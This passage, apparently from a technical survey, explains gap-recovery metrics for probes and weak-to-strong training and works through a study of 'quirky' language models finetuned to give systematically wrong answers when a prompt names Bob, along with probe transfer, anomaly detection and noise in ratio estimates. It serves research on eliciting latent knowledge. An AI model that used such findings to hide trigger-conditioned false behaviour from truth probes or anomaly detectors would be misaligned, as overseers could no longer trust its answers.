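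Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to detect malicious computer commands. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced training data. When they added a remark to each GSM8K prompt that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. High SGR on ordinary benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a probe will transfer to data with such distractions.

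### Three kinds of ceiling

The ceiling can be a supervised probe, a prompt with correct examples or a finetuned model. The StrategyQA results of Hase and colleagues show how much the choice matters. Zero-shot prompting, the floor, scored 62.40%, and a supervised probe scored 68.79%. If the probe is its own ceiling, G is 1 by definition. The other methods in the study give very different values:

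| Ceiling | Ceiling accuracy (%) | G for the probe |
|---|---|---|
| QLoRA finetuning, answer only | 66.36 | 1.61 |
| Prompt with correct examples, answer only | 70.04 | 0.84 |
| Prompt with correct examples and written reasoning | 72.86 | 0.61 |
| QLoRA finetuning with written reasoning | 75.09 | 0.50 |

A supervised probe is the best ceiling for comparing ways of finding a direction in the activations. If it uses the same layer and test questions as an unsupervised probe, the two differ mainly in how they learned their weights. But this ceiling leaves out anything a linear probe cannot extract.

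A prompt with correct examples is a practical alternative to a probe if a few labels are available. The comparison is less controlled, though, because the examples change the activations that the model computes for the question. Written reasoning changes even more, since the model generates intermediate steps before it answers. A probe that reads the activations without those steps may score lower because the model had not yet computed the answer, rather than because the probe failed to detect it.

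A finetuned model often gives the highest ceiling, though not always, as the first row of the table shows. Finetuning can also teach the model things it did not know, especially with many examples. Part of the gap would then be knowledge that no probe could have elicited from the original model. Hase and colleagues think their small training sets mostly brought out existing knowledge, which is plausible with eight or ten examples but harder to assume with tens of thousands.

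### When the ceiling is too low

A ceiling that underestimates what the model can do inflates G. Suppose the floor is 0.70, the probe scores 0.80 and a well-trained ceiling would score 0.90, so G should be 0.50. If poor training lowers the ceiling to 0.84, the same probe gets a G of 0.71. If the ceiling drops to 0.78, G rises to 1.25.

The most common cause is probably too little training data. Hase and colleagues combined activations from two layers, so their probes had 16,384 inputs, but they trained them on only 160 examples. They used regularisation, a penalty on large weights, to keep the probes stable, but more examples might still have raised the probes' accuracy.

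Shrivastava and colleagues measured how the finetuning ceiling changes with more labelled data. The ICM paper had used fewer than 3,000 labelled examples per dataset for its ceiling, though GSM8K and Alpaca offer more than ten times as many. Finetuning on all the available examples raised the ceiling by about 10 points. Most of the simple unsupervised methods did not improve with the extra data, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. If the floor is 50% and an unsupervised method scores 75%, raising the ceiling from 80% to 90% reduces G from 0.83 to 0.63. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing most of the gap to the ceiling from the smaller training set is not very demanding.

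The choice of layer matters because truth may be easier to read at some layers than at others. Canavan and colleagues used one layer for all their probes, the one where CCS worked best on the original GSM8K questions. This is a reasonable way to keep the comparison fair, but the supervised probe might have scored higher at another layer. In that case, its score underestimates what probes can find in the model, and the CCS probe's G is too high. Hase and colleagues used the middle and last layers together because the combination did better in early tests than either layer alone. But a poor layer does not always inflate G. With a floor of 0.70, G stays at 0.50 if the layer lowers the probe from 0.80 to 0.75 and the ceiling from 0.90 to 0.80.

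Wrong training labels can lower the ceiling too. Hase and colleagues tested this with probes on MMLU-STEM-5, assuming that people mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, the probe trained on easy questions did better on the hard test than the probe trained on hard questions. SGR would then be above 100% if the hard-trained probe still beat zero-shot prompting. They also compared training sets of equal cost, assuming that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. The easy set gave better results more often than not, because the same budget bought twice as many examples.

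Errors in the test labels have a different effect. Suppose that a fraction e of the labels on a yes-or-no test are wrong at random, and that a probe's true accuracy is a. Its measured accuracy is then

(1 − e)a + e(1 − a) = e + (1 − 2e)a

This is a linear rescaling, so G doesn't change if it applies equally to the floor, the probe and the ceiling, and e is not 0.5. If the wrong labels follow a pattern, such as a common misconception that some models share, the errors no longer cancel.

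### When a method beats its ceiling

Several methods that use no correct labels have matched or beaten ceilings that use them. ICM matched finetuning on correct labels on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On Alpaca, it did substantially better than training on human preference labels, so G would be above 1 with the human-trained model as the ceiling. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that some of the TruthfulQA result may come from leakage. The dataset pairs each question with several responses, and ICM's consistency rule uses information about which of them have the same correct label. If the model labels one response confidently, the rule can determine the labels of the others.

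On GSM8K, one of the unsupervised methods in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) beat zero-shot prompting by 39.2 points. It also beat its supervised counterpart, even though the paper calls its supervised results an upper bound. The supervised method may have had too few examples, noisy labels or poor training settings, or the unsupervised method may have learned better from the same data.

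### Splitting the shortfall

A probe or student can also fall short of its ceiling because it learned from poor labels or because it was tested on a different kind of data from the kind it learned from. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a third score to separate these two causes in reward models, which predict which of two chatbot replies people will prefer. A small teacher model labels a source dataset, a larger student learns from those labels, and the researchers test the student on a different target dataset.

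One ceiling is a strong model trained on correct labels from the target dataset. The extra score comes from the same kind of model trained on correct labels from the source dataset. Here are the results for Llama models with HelpSteer3 as the source and Anthropic Helpful as the target, both of which consist of preferences about helpfulness:

| Model | Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful (%) |
|---|---|
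| Strong model, correct labels from the target | 72.64 |
| Strong model, correct labels from the source | 60.98 |
| Strong student, weak labels from the source | 54.42 |
| Weak teacher | 52.96 |

The student falls 18.22 points short of the target-trained ceiling. Transfer accounts for 11.66 of these points, since even a model trained on correct source labels loses that much on the new dataset. The other 6.56 points are the additional loss from training on the weak teacher's labels instead of correct ones. With the teacher as the floor, the student recovers 7% of the gap to the target-trained ceiling (1.46 / 19.68) and 18% of the gap to the source-trained ceiling (1.46 / 8.02).

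The difference is much larger for ANCHOR, Le and colleagues' training method, which penalises the student when its activations move too far from those of the original model. On the same pair of datasets, the ANCHOR student scored 61.15%, so it recovered 42% of the gap to the target-trained ceiling and 102% of the gap to the source-trained one. The student transferred about as well as a model trained with correct source labels, but scored far below a model trained on the target.

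Averaged over all the transfers that Le and colleagues tested, the transfer part was 5.22 points. The weak-supervision part was 1.15 points for plain training on weak labels, 0.23 for ANCHOR, and 2.83 for SEAM, a method in which the strong model writes reasons and the weak model uses them to choose a label. For plain training, transfer therefore accounts for 5.22 points of the 6.37-point shortfall, or 82%. Better weak labels could do little to reduce that part.

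The transfer part depends on more than how well the model generalises. Anthropic Helpful has about 115,000 training pairs and HelpSteer3 about 18,000, so some of the target-trained model's lead may come from having more data. The datasets also differ in reply length and in how annotators chose between replies. A reward model can lose points on the target because the target's annotators preferred different things.

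A source-trained ceiling can fall below the floor. With Qwen models and the same two datasets, the weak teacher scored 59.43% on the target and the strong model trained on correct source labels scored 58.40%. A student trained with the confidence term from OpenAI's experiments scored 57.85%, worse than both, yet its G is −1.58 / −1.03, or 153%. With the target-trained ceiling of 71.31%, its G is a more sensible −13%.

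The same split works for probes, with a supervised probe trained on the source data as the extra score. SGR reflects only the loss from transfer, because the easy examples have correct labels. The original PGR reflects only the loss from weak supervision, because the student and the ceiling model learn the same task. An unsupervised probe applied to a new dataset can have both losses. Suppose a CCS probe trained on one dataset scores 0.76 on a second. On that second dataset, a supervised probe trained on the first scores 0.78, and one trained on the second scores 0.90. Transfer accounts for 0.12 of the 0.14 shortfall, so an unsupervised method that found exactly the same direction as the supervised source probe would gain only 0.02.

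## A worked case: probing models trained to give wrong answers

Transfer is the main difficulty in an experiment that Mallen and colleagues released in 2023 and presented at the COLM conference in 2024. They finetuned language models to give wrong answers to some prompts and trained probes on prompts the models answered correctly. They then used PGR to measure how well the probes identified the right answers on prompts the models answered wrongly.

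The design mirrors the practical problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). People can label only questions whose answers they can check, as in the easy-to-hard transfer that Hase and colleagues studied. A model will probably answer these easier questions correctly, but its answers to harder ones may be false. A useful probe must therefore transfer from easy questions to hard ones, and from truthful answers to untruthful ones.

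### How the models learned to answer wrongly

Every prompt contains a name. If the name is Alice, finetuning teaches the model to give the correct answer. If it is Bob, the model learns to follow a faulty rule. Mallen and colleagues wrote a rule for each of 12 datasets of two-choice questions:

| Dataset | Question | Bob's rule | Hard questions involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | Is it the region's largest city? | Small cities |
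| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Is its longitude above 0? | Small cities |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? | Small cities |
| Authors | Did this person write this book? | Is the author's first name right? | Books with few ratings |
| SciQ | Is this the answer to the science question? | Does it appear in the accompanying text? | High error for Pythia models |
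| Sentiment | Is this review positive or negative? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | High error for Pythia models |
| NLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second sentence contain a negation, such as "not"? | High error for Pythia models |
| Five arithmetic datasets | Is this result correct? | Is it the correct result with the first digit raised by one? | Large numbers |

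The arithmetic datasets cover addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition and squaring. Alice answers "True" to 12² = 144 and "False" to 12² = 244, while Bob does the reverse. Both answer "False" to 12² = 149. Bob's errors are therefore systematic, like a common misconception, and he answers some questions correctly.

The team finetuned eight base models on each dataset separately, which gave 96 quirky models. Six of the base models were Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and the other two were Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains few weights, to change the models as little as possible.

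The easiest 25% of each dataset counts as easy and the hardest 25% as hard. This split doesn't work for the population dataset, where the "easy" cities are the largest. All of them have more than 30,000 people, so every easy example has the same answer and a supervised probe has nothing to learn. The PGR results therefore cover the other 11 datasets. The finetuned models did somewhat worse on the hard questions in most datasets, but Mallen and colleagues caution against treating this as a measure of difficulty for people.

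### Seven probes and a random baseline

The study compares seven linear probes. Logistic regression, difference-in-means and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers. LDA adjusts the difference in means for the way activations vary within each class. The other four probes are CCS, CRC and contrast-pair versions of logistic regression and difference-in-means, and they read the activations at the answer token. The contrast-pair versions of logistic regression and difference-in-means learn from correct labels and take the activations of both halves of each pair as input. The finetuning did not cover activations at the answer token, so Mallen and colleagues advise caution about all the contrast-pair results.

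A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to predict either whether a statement is true or what the model is about to answer. These always match when the model answers correctly, so the training data can't be used to tell which one the probe has learned. They differ on Bob's prompts, where only a probe that has learned to predict truth is useful.

To find out what the probes had learned, the team scored them on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. An AUROC of 1 on these questions means that the probe's ranking fully matches Alice's answers, and 0 means that it fully matches Bob's. Probes trained on Alice's answers mostly kept predicting her answers in Bob's prompts. Probes trained on Bob's answers didn't follow the model's output in Alice's prompts either. Where Alice and Bob give the same answer, logistic-regression probes trained on Alice agreed with those trained on Bob 75% of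 the time, which would not happen if the Bob-trained probes simply reversed their predictions when the name changed.

The random baseline consists of ten million random directions at the last prompt token. Mallen and colleagues set each direction's sign using Alice's easy examples, then tested the direction on Bob's hard ones. Reasonably good classifiers were common, and slightly more than half of the directions tracked the truth in Bob's prompts. About half would do so by luck if the sign carried no information from Alice to Bob, so setting the sign gives a random probe only a small advantage on average. Contrast pairs have no such baseline.

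### Which layer to probe

The team trained a probe on every layer and needed a way to choose one without labels from Bob's prompts. Probes on early layers found little, while those on middle layers transferred well. In later layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts sometimes matched the model's wrong answers when the name changed to Bob.

Their rule, called the Earliest Informative Layer, uses only the probe's AUROC on held-out data of the kind it trained on. A layer l counts as informative if

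AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5)

where AUROC_max is the best value at any layer. The rule picks the earliest layer that qualifies. If the best layer reaches 0.90, for example, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. If every layer scores below chance, no layer qualifies and the rule falls back on the middle one.

A more recent study, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), picks the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data. The two rules can select very different layers. If AUROC is 0.88 at layer 12 and peaks at 0.90 at layer 25, the older rule picks layer 12 and the newer one picks layer 25. In a quirky model, the probe at layer 25 would be more likely to follow Bob's answers. The older rule's 5% tolerance gives up a little accuracy on familiar data to reduce that risk.

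The choice of layer matters less for CCS and CRC. Their AUROC on Alice's easy examples predicted their AUROC on Bob's hard ones well across layers and models, and they rarely followed the model's wrong answers. Supervised probes scored better on familiar data, but those scores predicted transfer less reliably.

### Computing the headline figure

Mallen and colleagues obtain both reference scores for PGR from the same finetuned model:

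- The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts.
- The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts.

Both probes read the final layer, and both scores measure how well the probe separates true statements from false ones. Here, PGR is the fraction of the gap between Bob's unreliable answers and Alice's better ones that a probe recovers in Bob's prompts. This setup has no weaker supervisor, unlike the OpenAI experiments that gave the metric its name.

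The team computed both scores from probes instead of the model's own answers because a finetuned model may not have fully learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob, in which case its answers would not clearly separate the two. They found that using the model's answers gave similar results.

In the main test, probes learn from Alice's easy questions and have to classify Bob's hard ones. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, averaged an AUROC of 0.79. The floor on hard questions averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87:

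PGR = (0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.26 / 0.34 ≈ 0.76

The paper reports 75%, and the small difference comes from rounding. The team averages the AUROCs before dividing, because the capitals and authors datasets give unstable PGR values on their own.

When training and testing both use questions of all difficulties, so that only the name changes, the same method recovers 89% of the gap. The floor is again 0.53 and the ceiling is 0.89, which implies an AUROC of about 0.85 for the probe. Adding the shift from easy to hard questions therefore lowers PGR by 14 points and AUROC by about 0.06. Some of that AUROC drop is unrelated to transfer, since the ceiling is also 0.02 lower on hard questions.

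The average floor of 0.53 looks like chance, but it combines very different values. Here are four of the datasets, with the probe's AUROC worked back from the rounded figures:

| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | PGR of best method | Its AUROC | PGR of a probe at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.89 | −4.50 |
| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.97 | −0.63 |
| Subtraction | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
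| Squaring | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

The floor is below 0.5 for subtraction and squaring because Bob's rule accepts only false results, so a probe that learns his labels tends to rank those false statements above true ones. Ranking the squaring statements at random gives an AUROC of 0.5, but still a PGR of 0.24 / 0.56, or 0.43. The best method's PGR of 0.75 on squaring is therefore less impressive than it looks, and its AUROC there is far below its AUROC on SciQ, where PGR is only 0.40. On the arithmetic datasets, a probe's PGR has to be well above the value for chance, not just above 0, to show that the probe finds the truth.

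### How the methods compare

The table gives each method's average PGR with and without the shift in difficulty. The approximate AUROCs are for the harder test and are calculated from that test's average floor and ceiling.

| Method | Alice to Bob, all questions | Alice's easy to Bob's hard | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Difference-in-means on contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
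| Difference-in-means | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| LDA | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| CRC | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

All five supervised methods beat CCS and CRC. The fairest comparison for CCS is with logistic regression on contrast pairs, since both use the same activations. In that comparison, labels add 0.21 to PGR, or about 0.07 to AUROC. The supervised methods score similarly, and a difference as small as the 0.01 between difference-in-means and ordinary logistic regression means little. Difference-in-means loses the least from the shift to hard questions, 0.07 compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the other methods. It also transferred better from easy to hard questions than the other supervised methods in a separate test on Alice's prompts alone.

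CCS and CRC need no labels to find their direction, so they can train on hard questions and on prompts where the model can't be trusted, a potential advantage that this comparison leaves out. Mallen and colleagues tested this by fitting both methods on all the examples, including Bob's, and using correct labels to set the sign. Even so, PGR fell from 0.54 to 0.15 for CCS and to 0.36 for CRC. A PGR of 0.15 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58, not far above chance.

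One possible reason is that Bob's answers also satisfy the CCS penalties. If his rule accepts a statement, it rejects the opposite, so a direction that tracks his answers can be as consistent and confident as one that tracks the truth. Adding his prompts to the training data could make CCS more likely to find such a direction. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and CRC gain nothing directly from being unsupervised. In their view, the strength of these methods is that they rarely track the model's wrong answers, and a supervised method with the same tendency might do better than either.

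The ranking also depends somewhat on how the models learned their quirks. The team repeated the experiment with full finetuning, which updates all the weights, for every model except the largest Pythia. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell from 0.76 to 0.69, while CCS rose from 0.53 to 0.58. The difference between them shrank from 0.23 to 0.11, although the floor and ceiling each changed by only 0.01. Average PGR was also higher for more capable base models, so the results for small Pythia models may understate how well probes can work on larger ones.

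### Why the best probe falls short

The best probe leaves a quarter of the gap unrecovered on Bob's hard questions. Either the truth is harder to read from the activations when the name is Bob, or the probe learned a direction from Alice's easy questions that doesn't fit Bob's hard ones.

To separate these explanations, Mallen and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on Bob's prompts with correct labels. It reached an AUROC of 0.862 on held-out examples, compared with a ceiling of 0.867 in Alice's prompts, for a PGR of 0.984. When trained on correct labels from Bob's prompts, a linear probe can therefore identify the right answers there almost as well as in Alice's.

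The best transferred probe is about 0.08 below the ceiling. By the check's estimate, only 0.005 of that is because the truth is less readable, and nearly all the rest is lost in transfer. This split is approximate because the check used the final layer and the last prompt token, while the best probe used contrast pairs and usually an earlier layer. Still, it suggests that a better way of choosing the direction could recover much of the missing quarter without a more complex probe.

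Of the 25 points of PGR missing on Bob's hard questions, 11 come from changing the name and 14 from the shift in difficulty.

### How prompt wording affects PGR

The main experiments use one prompt template per dataset. In a further test with Mistral 7B, the team finetuned and probed the model with more varied wording. A "mixture" setup draws each prompt at random from ten or more templates that differ in style and syntax. A "standardized" setup also varies the wording, but places it in a fixed frame that ends with "Is the statement factually correct?" These are the PGR values for transfer from Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions, with the reference AUROCs below them:

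| | Single template | Mixture | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| CCS | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| CRC | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| CRC fitted on all data | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.67 |
| Floor (AUROC) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Ceiling (AUROC) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

With mixed templates, the PGR of CCS falls from 0.67 to −0.01, and its AUROC falls from about 0.82 to 0.56, the same as the floor. The floor and ceiling hardly move, so the drop in PGR comes from the probe, not its reference scores. Supervised probes could still separate true from false in Alice's prompts, and logistic regression on contrast pairs still transferred well to Bob's, so the information CCS missed was still there.

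CCS and CRC are probably more vulnerable because their training doesn't specify which difference between the two copies matters. Varied wording adds differences unrelated to truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) found a similar weakness in the same model with a different kind of distraction. Each prompt asked about the sentiment of a film review and included a randomly chosen verdict from a fictional expert, also called Alice. Most CCS probes then classified the reviews no better than chance. Normalising the activations differently before training raised the probes' average accuracy.

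The fixed frame restores most of what CCS lost. CRC fitted on all the data reaches 0.67, slightly above the 0.64 it gets from Alice's easy examples alone, so the finding that these methods do worse with more data depends on the template, at least for CRC on this model. Difference-in-means also overtakes logistic regression on contrast pairs as the best method, so a ranking based on one template may not hold for another.

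### Later uses of the benchmark

Later studies have used the quirky datasets with other measures. EleutherAI tested VINC-S, an extension of CRC that can also use labels and rewards a probe for giving similar scores to paraphrases of a statement. The team still trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, but reported plain AUROC. With standardized templates and AUROC averaged over all layers, the best VINC-S settings reached 0.648, compared with 0.63 for difference-in-means and 0.611 for CRC. The team considered all the effects small and the project largely unsuccessful. These figures aren't comparable with the original study's 0.79, because they average over all layers, including many that the layer rule would exclude.

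*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) uses the datasets for a different task, anomaly detection, which the original paper had also tried. An anomaly detector learns what activations look like when the model answers normally and flags prompts where they look different. The goal is to detect when the model is behaving like Bob, not to find the right answer. The best detectors in the original paper reached an average AUROC of 0.95.

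Johnston and colleagues suspected that detectors could do well by recognising the name Alice. They replaced the two names with 16 that called for correct answers and 16 that called for Bob's rule, and tested the detectors on names held out from training. For Mistral 7B, detection became harder on most datasets, sometimes much harder. A probe that predicts truth can't get its answers from the name alone, so this shortcut doesn't directly undermine the PGR results. But those results also rest on only two names, and it is unclear how well the probes would transfer to other triggers.

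The newer study also found that Llama 3.1 8B failed to learn Bob's behaviour on SciQ, hemisphere and authors, and that Mistral failed on modular addition and authors. These failures affect PGR because if a model answers similarly for both names, the floor and ceiling nearly coincide and there is little gap to recover. Johnston and colleagues therefore measured each model's "quirkiness", which is how much better its answers match the named character's labels than the other character's, and excluded models that had not learned the behaviour.

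They also found that over 99% of the easy SciQ statements were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false. They had modified the datasets, but if the original quarters are similarly unbalanced, the SciQ probes had very few false statements to learn from and very few true ones in the test. This might partly explain the low PGR on SciQ.

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.1% accuracy on "Quirky LM" with Llama-3-8B, compared with 76.8% for CCS and 71.3% for a linear probe. This reverses the original order of supervised and unsupervised methods but is weak evidence against the earlier result. The paper describes the benchmark as 1,200 factual questions, which doesn't match the 12 datasets, and it gives no floor or ceiling from which to compute PGR.

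Another recent test uses a persona that contradicts the facts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a truth probe that read the last token of each statement scored 0.628, close to chance. A version that read the token marking the end of the model's turn scored 0.900. But this change also lowered the score on two of the paper's three tests for confounding signals, so the higher score doesn't prove that the probe tracked truth better. Token position complicates the quirky-model comparison too. Logistic regression has a PGR of 0.68 at the last prompt token and 0.75 on contrast pairs, but the contrast-pair version reads a different token and uses two sets of activations, so the improvement could come from either difference.

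## Noise, small gaps and averaging

In Mallen and colleagues' quirky-model experiment, CCS has an overall PGR of 0.54, but its PGR is −6.68 on the capitals dataset and −14.59 on the authors dataset. The floor and ceiling are 0.89 and 0.93 on capitals, and both round to 0.64 on authors. Dividing by such small gaps magnifies every difference between the probe and the floor, including differences due to chance.

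### How errors in the scores carry over to G

A score from a finite test set would differ slightly with other questions. The standard error measures the typical size of this random error. For a probe that answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), or about 0.0126. The floor and the ceiling also have random errors, which affect both the numerator and the denominator of G.

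Write D for the gap, C − F. Differentiating G = (S − F) / D shows how fast G changes with each score:

- by 1 / D for each unit of S
- by −(1 − G) / D for each unit of F
- by −G / D for each unit of C

Small errors e_S, e_F and e_C therefore change G by about

[e_S − (1 − G) e_F − G e_C] / D

The variance of a score is its squared standard error. If the three errors are independent, their variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient:

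Var(G) ≈ [Var(S) + (1 − G)² Var(F) + G² Var(C)] / D²

Errors in the floor matter most when G is near 0, and errors in the ceiling when G is near 1. Suppose all three scores have a standard error of 0.0126 and G is 0.75. The square root of the numerator is then 0.0126 × √1.625, or about 0.016. The standard error of G is about 0.05 with a gap of 0.34, the average in the quirky-model experiment, and about 0.40 with a gap of 0.04, as on capitals. Reducing the latter to 0.10 would take 16 times as many test questions, or about 16,000.

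Extreme values of G are also the least precise, because G appears in the numerator of the formula for its standard error. With the same errors in the scores and a gap of 0.04, a G of −6.68 has a standard error of about 3.2.

The formula is an approximation, and it becomes unreliable when the gap is small compared with its own error. The standard error of D is 0.0126 × √2, or about 0.018, so a gap of 0.04 is little more than two standard errors from zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the measured gap would be zero or less on about one test set in 80. The errors in G are also lopsided. With a floor of 0.89, a probe at 0.92 and a ceiling of 0.93, G is 0.75. If the measured floor is one standard error too high and the measured ceiling one too low, G rises to 1.18. If both errors go the other way, G falls only to 0.65.

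### Shared test questions and the paired bootstrap

The independence assumption usually fails because researchers test the floor, the probe and the ceiling on the same questions. If the test set happens to contain many easy questions, all three scores rise together. An equal rise in all three leaves G unchanged, since the coefficients 1, −(1 − G) and −G sum to zero. The formula for independent errors then overstates the uncertainty. For example, if the three scores have equal standard errors and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of G halves and its standard error falls from 0.40 to 0.28.

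A paired bootstrap takes account of this correlation without a formula:

1. Draw questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. Some questions will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute F, S and C on that same sample.
3. Compute G from the three new scores.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the values.

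Drawing a separate sample for each score would ignore the correlation and usually make the interval too wide. When the gap is small, some samples will have a gap of zero or less. Researchers should report how often this happens, because the values of G from those samples have the wrong sign or no meaning.

Resampling questions does not capture the noise that comes from the choice of training examples. Hase and colleagues account for both sources of noise in their estimates of SGR. They ran each experiment with five random seeds, each of which selected different training examples and left the rest for testing. The results form a table with one row per question and one column per seed, with a blank wherever a question served as a training example. Their block bootstrap resamples rows and columns 100,000 times. It draws the same rows for zero-shot prompting, easy training and hard training,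 because the test questions are the same, but draws the columns separately, because a seed for easy training has no counterpart in hard training.

The resulting 95% intervals on hard questions range from ±0.10 for ARC with difficulty defined by school grade to ±0.93 for StrategyQA, where the estimate is 0.72 and the interval runs from −0.21 to 1.65. Only two of the six estimates for hard questions, both for ARC, have intervals entirely above 0.70. The headline range of 70–100% covers only the point estimates, and the data are consistent with much lower values on the other datasets.

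Hase and colleagues call the results statistically significant, but their p-values test only whether SGR differs from 0, which is a much weaker claim than an SGR of 70%. Two of the six p-values, those for MMLU-STEM-5 and StrategyQA, are also above the usual threshold of 0.05. Both are 0.0788, even though the two intervals are very different and the one for MMLU-STEM-5 excludes 0. One of these p-values may be a copying error.

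More test questions can narrow the interval. On StrategyQA, it shrinks from ±0.93 with 427 hard questions to ±0.32 with all 2,290. But a wide gap and a large test set don't guarantee a precise estimate. On all GSM8K questions, the interval is ±0.39, although the gap is roughly 50 points and the test set has 2,065 problems. By the formula for independent errors, noise from the test questions alone would give about ±0.06. Most of the remaining uncertainty probably comes from the choice of worked examples for the prompt, and five seeds give only a rough estimate of how much that choice matters.

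Many studies report only the spread between training runs. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained strong models on labels from one or more weak models, with three seeds per experiment. The tasks were judging answers to science questions and slot filling, which means extracting details such as names from a user's request. With GPT2-Large as the supervisor on the science questions, the student's score had a standard deviation of 0.007 and the gap was 0.181, so PGR had a standard deviation of 0.034. With Pythia-1.4B as the supervisor on slot filling, the score's standard deviation was again 0.007, but the gap was only 0.068 and PGR's standard deviation was 0.095. The most extreme result came from slot filling with OPT-1.3B, where PGR was −0.066 ± 0.715.

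These figures still understate the uncertainty. Within rounding, they match the standard deviation of the student's score divided by the gap, a calculation that ignores uncertainty in the floor and ceiling. All three runs also use the same test set, so the differences between them don't reflect how much the results depend on the choice of questions.

### When the interval for G is unbounded

Fieller's method, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, produces an interval for a ratio without dividing by the noisy denominator. Write N for the numerator, S − F. If the true gap recovery is g, then N − gD should be zero apart from random error. The method tests every possible g and keeps those for which

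|N − gD| ≤ 1.96 × SE(N − gD)

where SE is the standard error, including any correlation between the scores. If the errors are roughly normal, the values that pass form a 95% interval.

With a gap of 0.34, a G of 0.75 and independent standard errors of 0.0126, the Fieller interval runs from 0.66 to 0.85. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors of G gives almost the same interval, 0.66 to 0.84. If the gap is 0.04 instead, this simpler method gives −0.04 to 1.54, while Fieller's interval runs from −0.25 to 3.35. Fieller's upper end is much higher because the true gap could be considerably smaller than 0.04.

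The interval has two finite ends only if the gap itself differs significantly from zero:

|D| > 1.96 × SE(D)

With independent standard errors of 0.0126, D has to exceed 0.035. If the floor and ceiling scores have a correlation of 0.5, 0.025 is enough. Below that limit, the interval can take two forms:

- It may include every number. This happens with a gap of 0.03 and a measured G of 0.75, if the errors are independent. The test then gives no usable information about G.
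- It may consist of two separate ranges. Suppose the floor is 0.64, the ceiling 0.65 and the probe 0.50. G could be anything below about −2.6 or above about 6.2. The probe is clearly worse than the floor, but the data don't show whether the ceiling is above or below the floor, so the sign of G is unknown.

The authors dataset may be close to the second case for CCS. Its floor and ceiling both round to 0.64, so they differ by less than 0.01. If the ceiling were 0.005 above the floor, the PGR of −14.59 for CCS would mean an AUROC about 0.07 below the floor. The difference-in-means probe has a PGR of 5.38 on the same dataset, which would put it about 0.03 above the floor. The two probes would then differ by only 0.10 in AUROC, despite a difference of 20 in PGR.

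### Averaging before or after dividing

A study with several datasets can either compute G for each dataset and average the results, or average the floors, probe scores and ceilings first and then compute a single G. Mallen and colleagues chose the second method. They explain that PGR can become arbitrarily large when a noisy floor and ceiling are close together, and that averaging AUROC first reduces the effect of this noise. They also say they are more interested in PGR for the whole population than in an average of separate PGRs.

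The choice greatly changes their results. The first column of figures below gives the published averages. The second gives the plain average of each method's eleven PGRs, calculated here from the paper's rounded values.

| Method | AUROC averaged first | PGRs averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Difference-in-means on contrast pairs | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.69 | 0.88 |
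| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| LDA | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| CCS | 0.54 | −1.46 |
| CRC | 0.54 | −2.05 |

Logistic regression on contrast pairs drops from first place to third, behind difference-in-means and ordinary logistic regression. Difference-in-means leads because of the authors dataset, where its PGR of 5.38 adds 0.49 to its average. The same dataset lowers the CCS average by 1.33. The ranking in the second column therefore mostly reflects tiny differences on a dataset with almost no gap.

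Averaging PGRs is much less risky when the gaps are similar. Cui and colleagues average them when several weak models supervise one student, since each weak model gives a different floor. In their best result on the science questions, five weak models scored between 0.685 and 0.731, the student scored 0.866 and the ceiling was 0.898. Both ways of averaging give about 0.83.

When the gaps differ widely, averaging first has a cost of its own. For k datasets,

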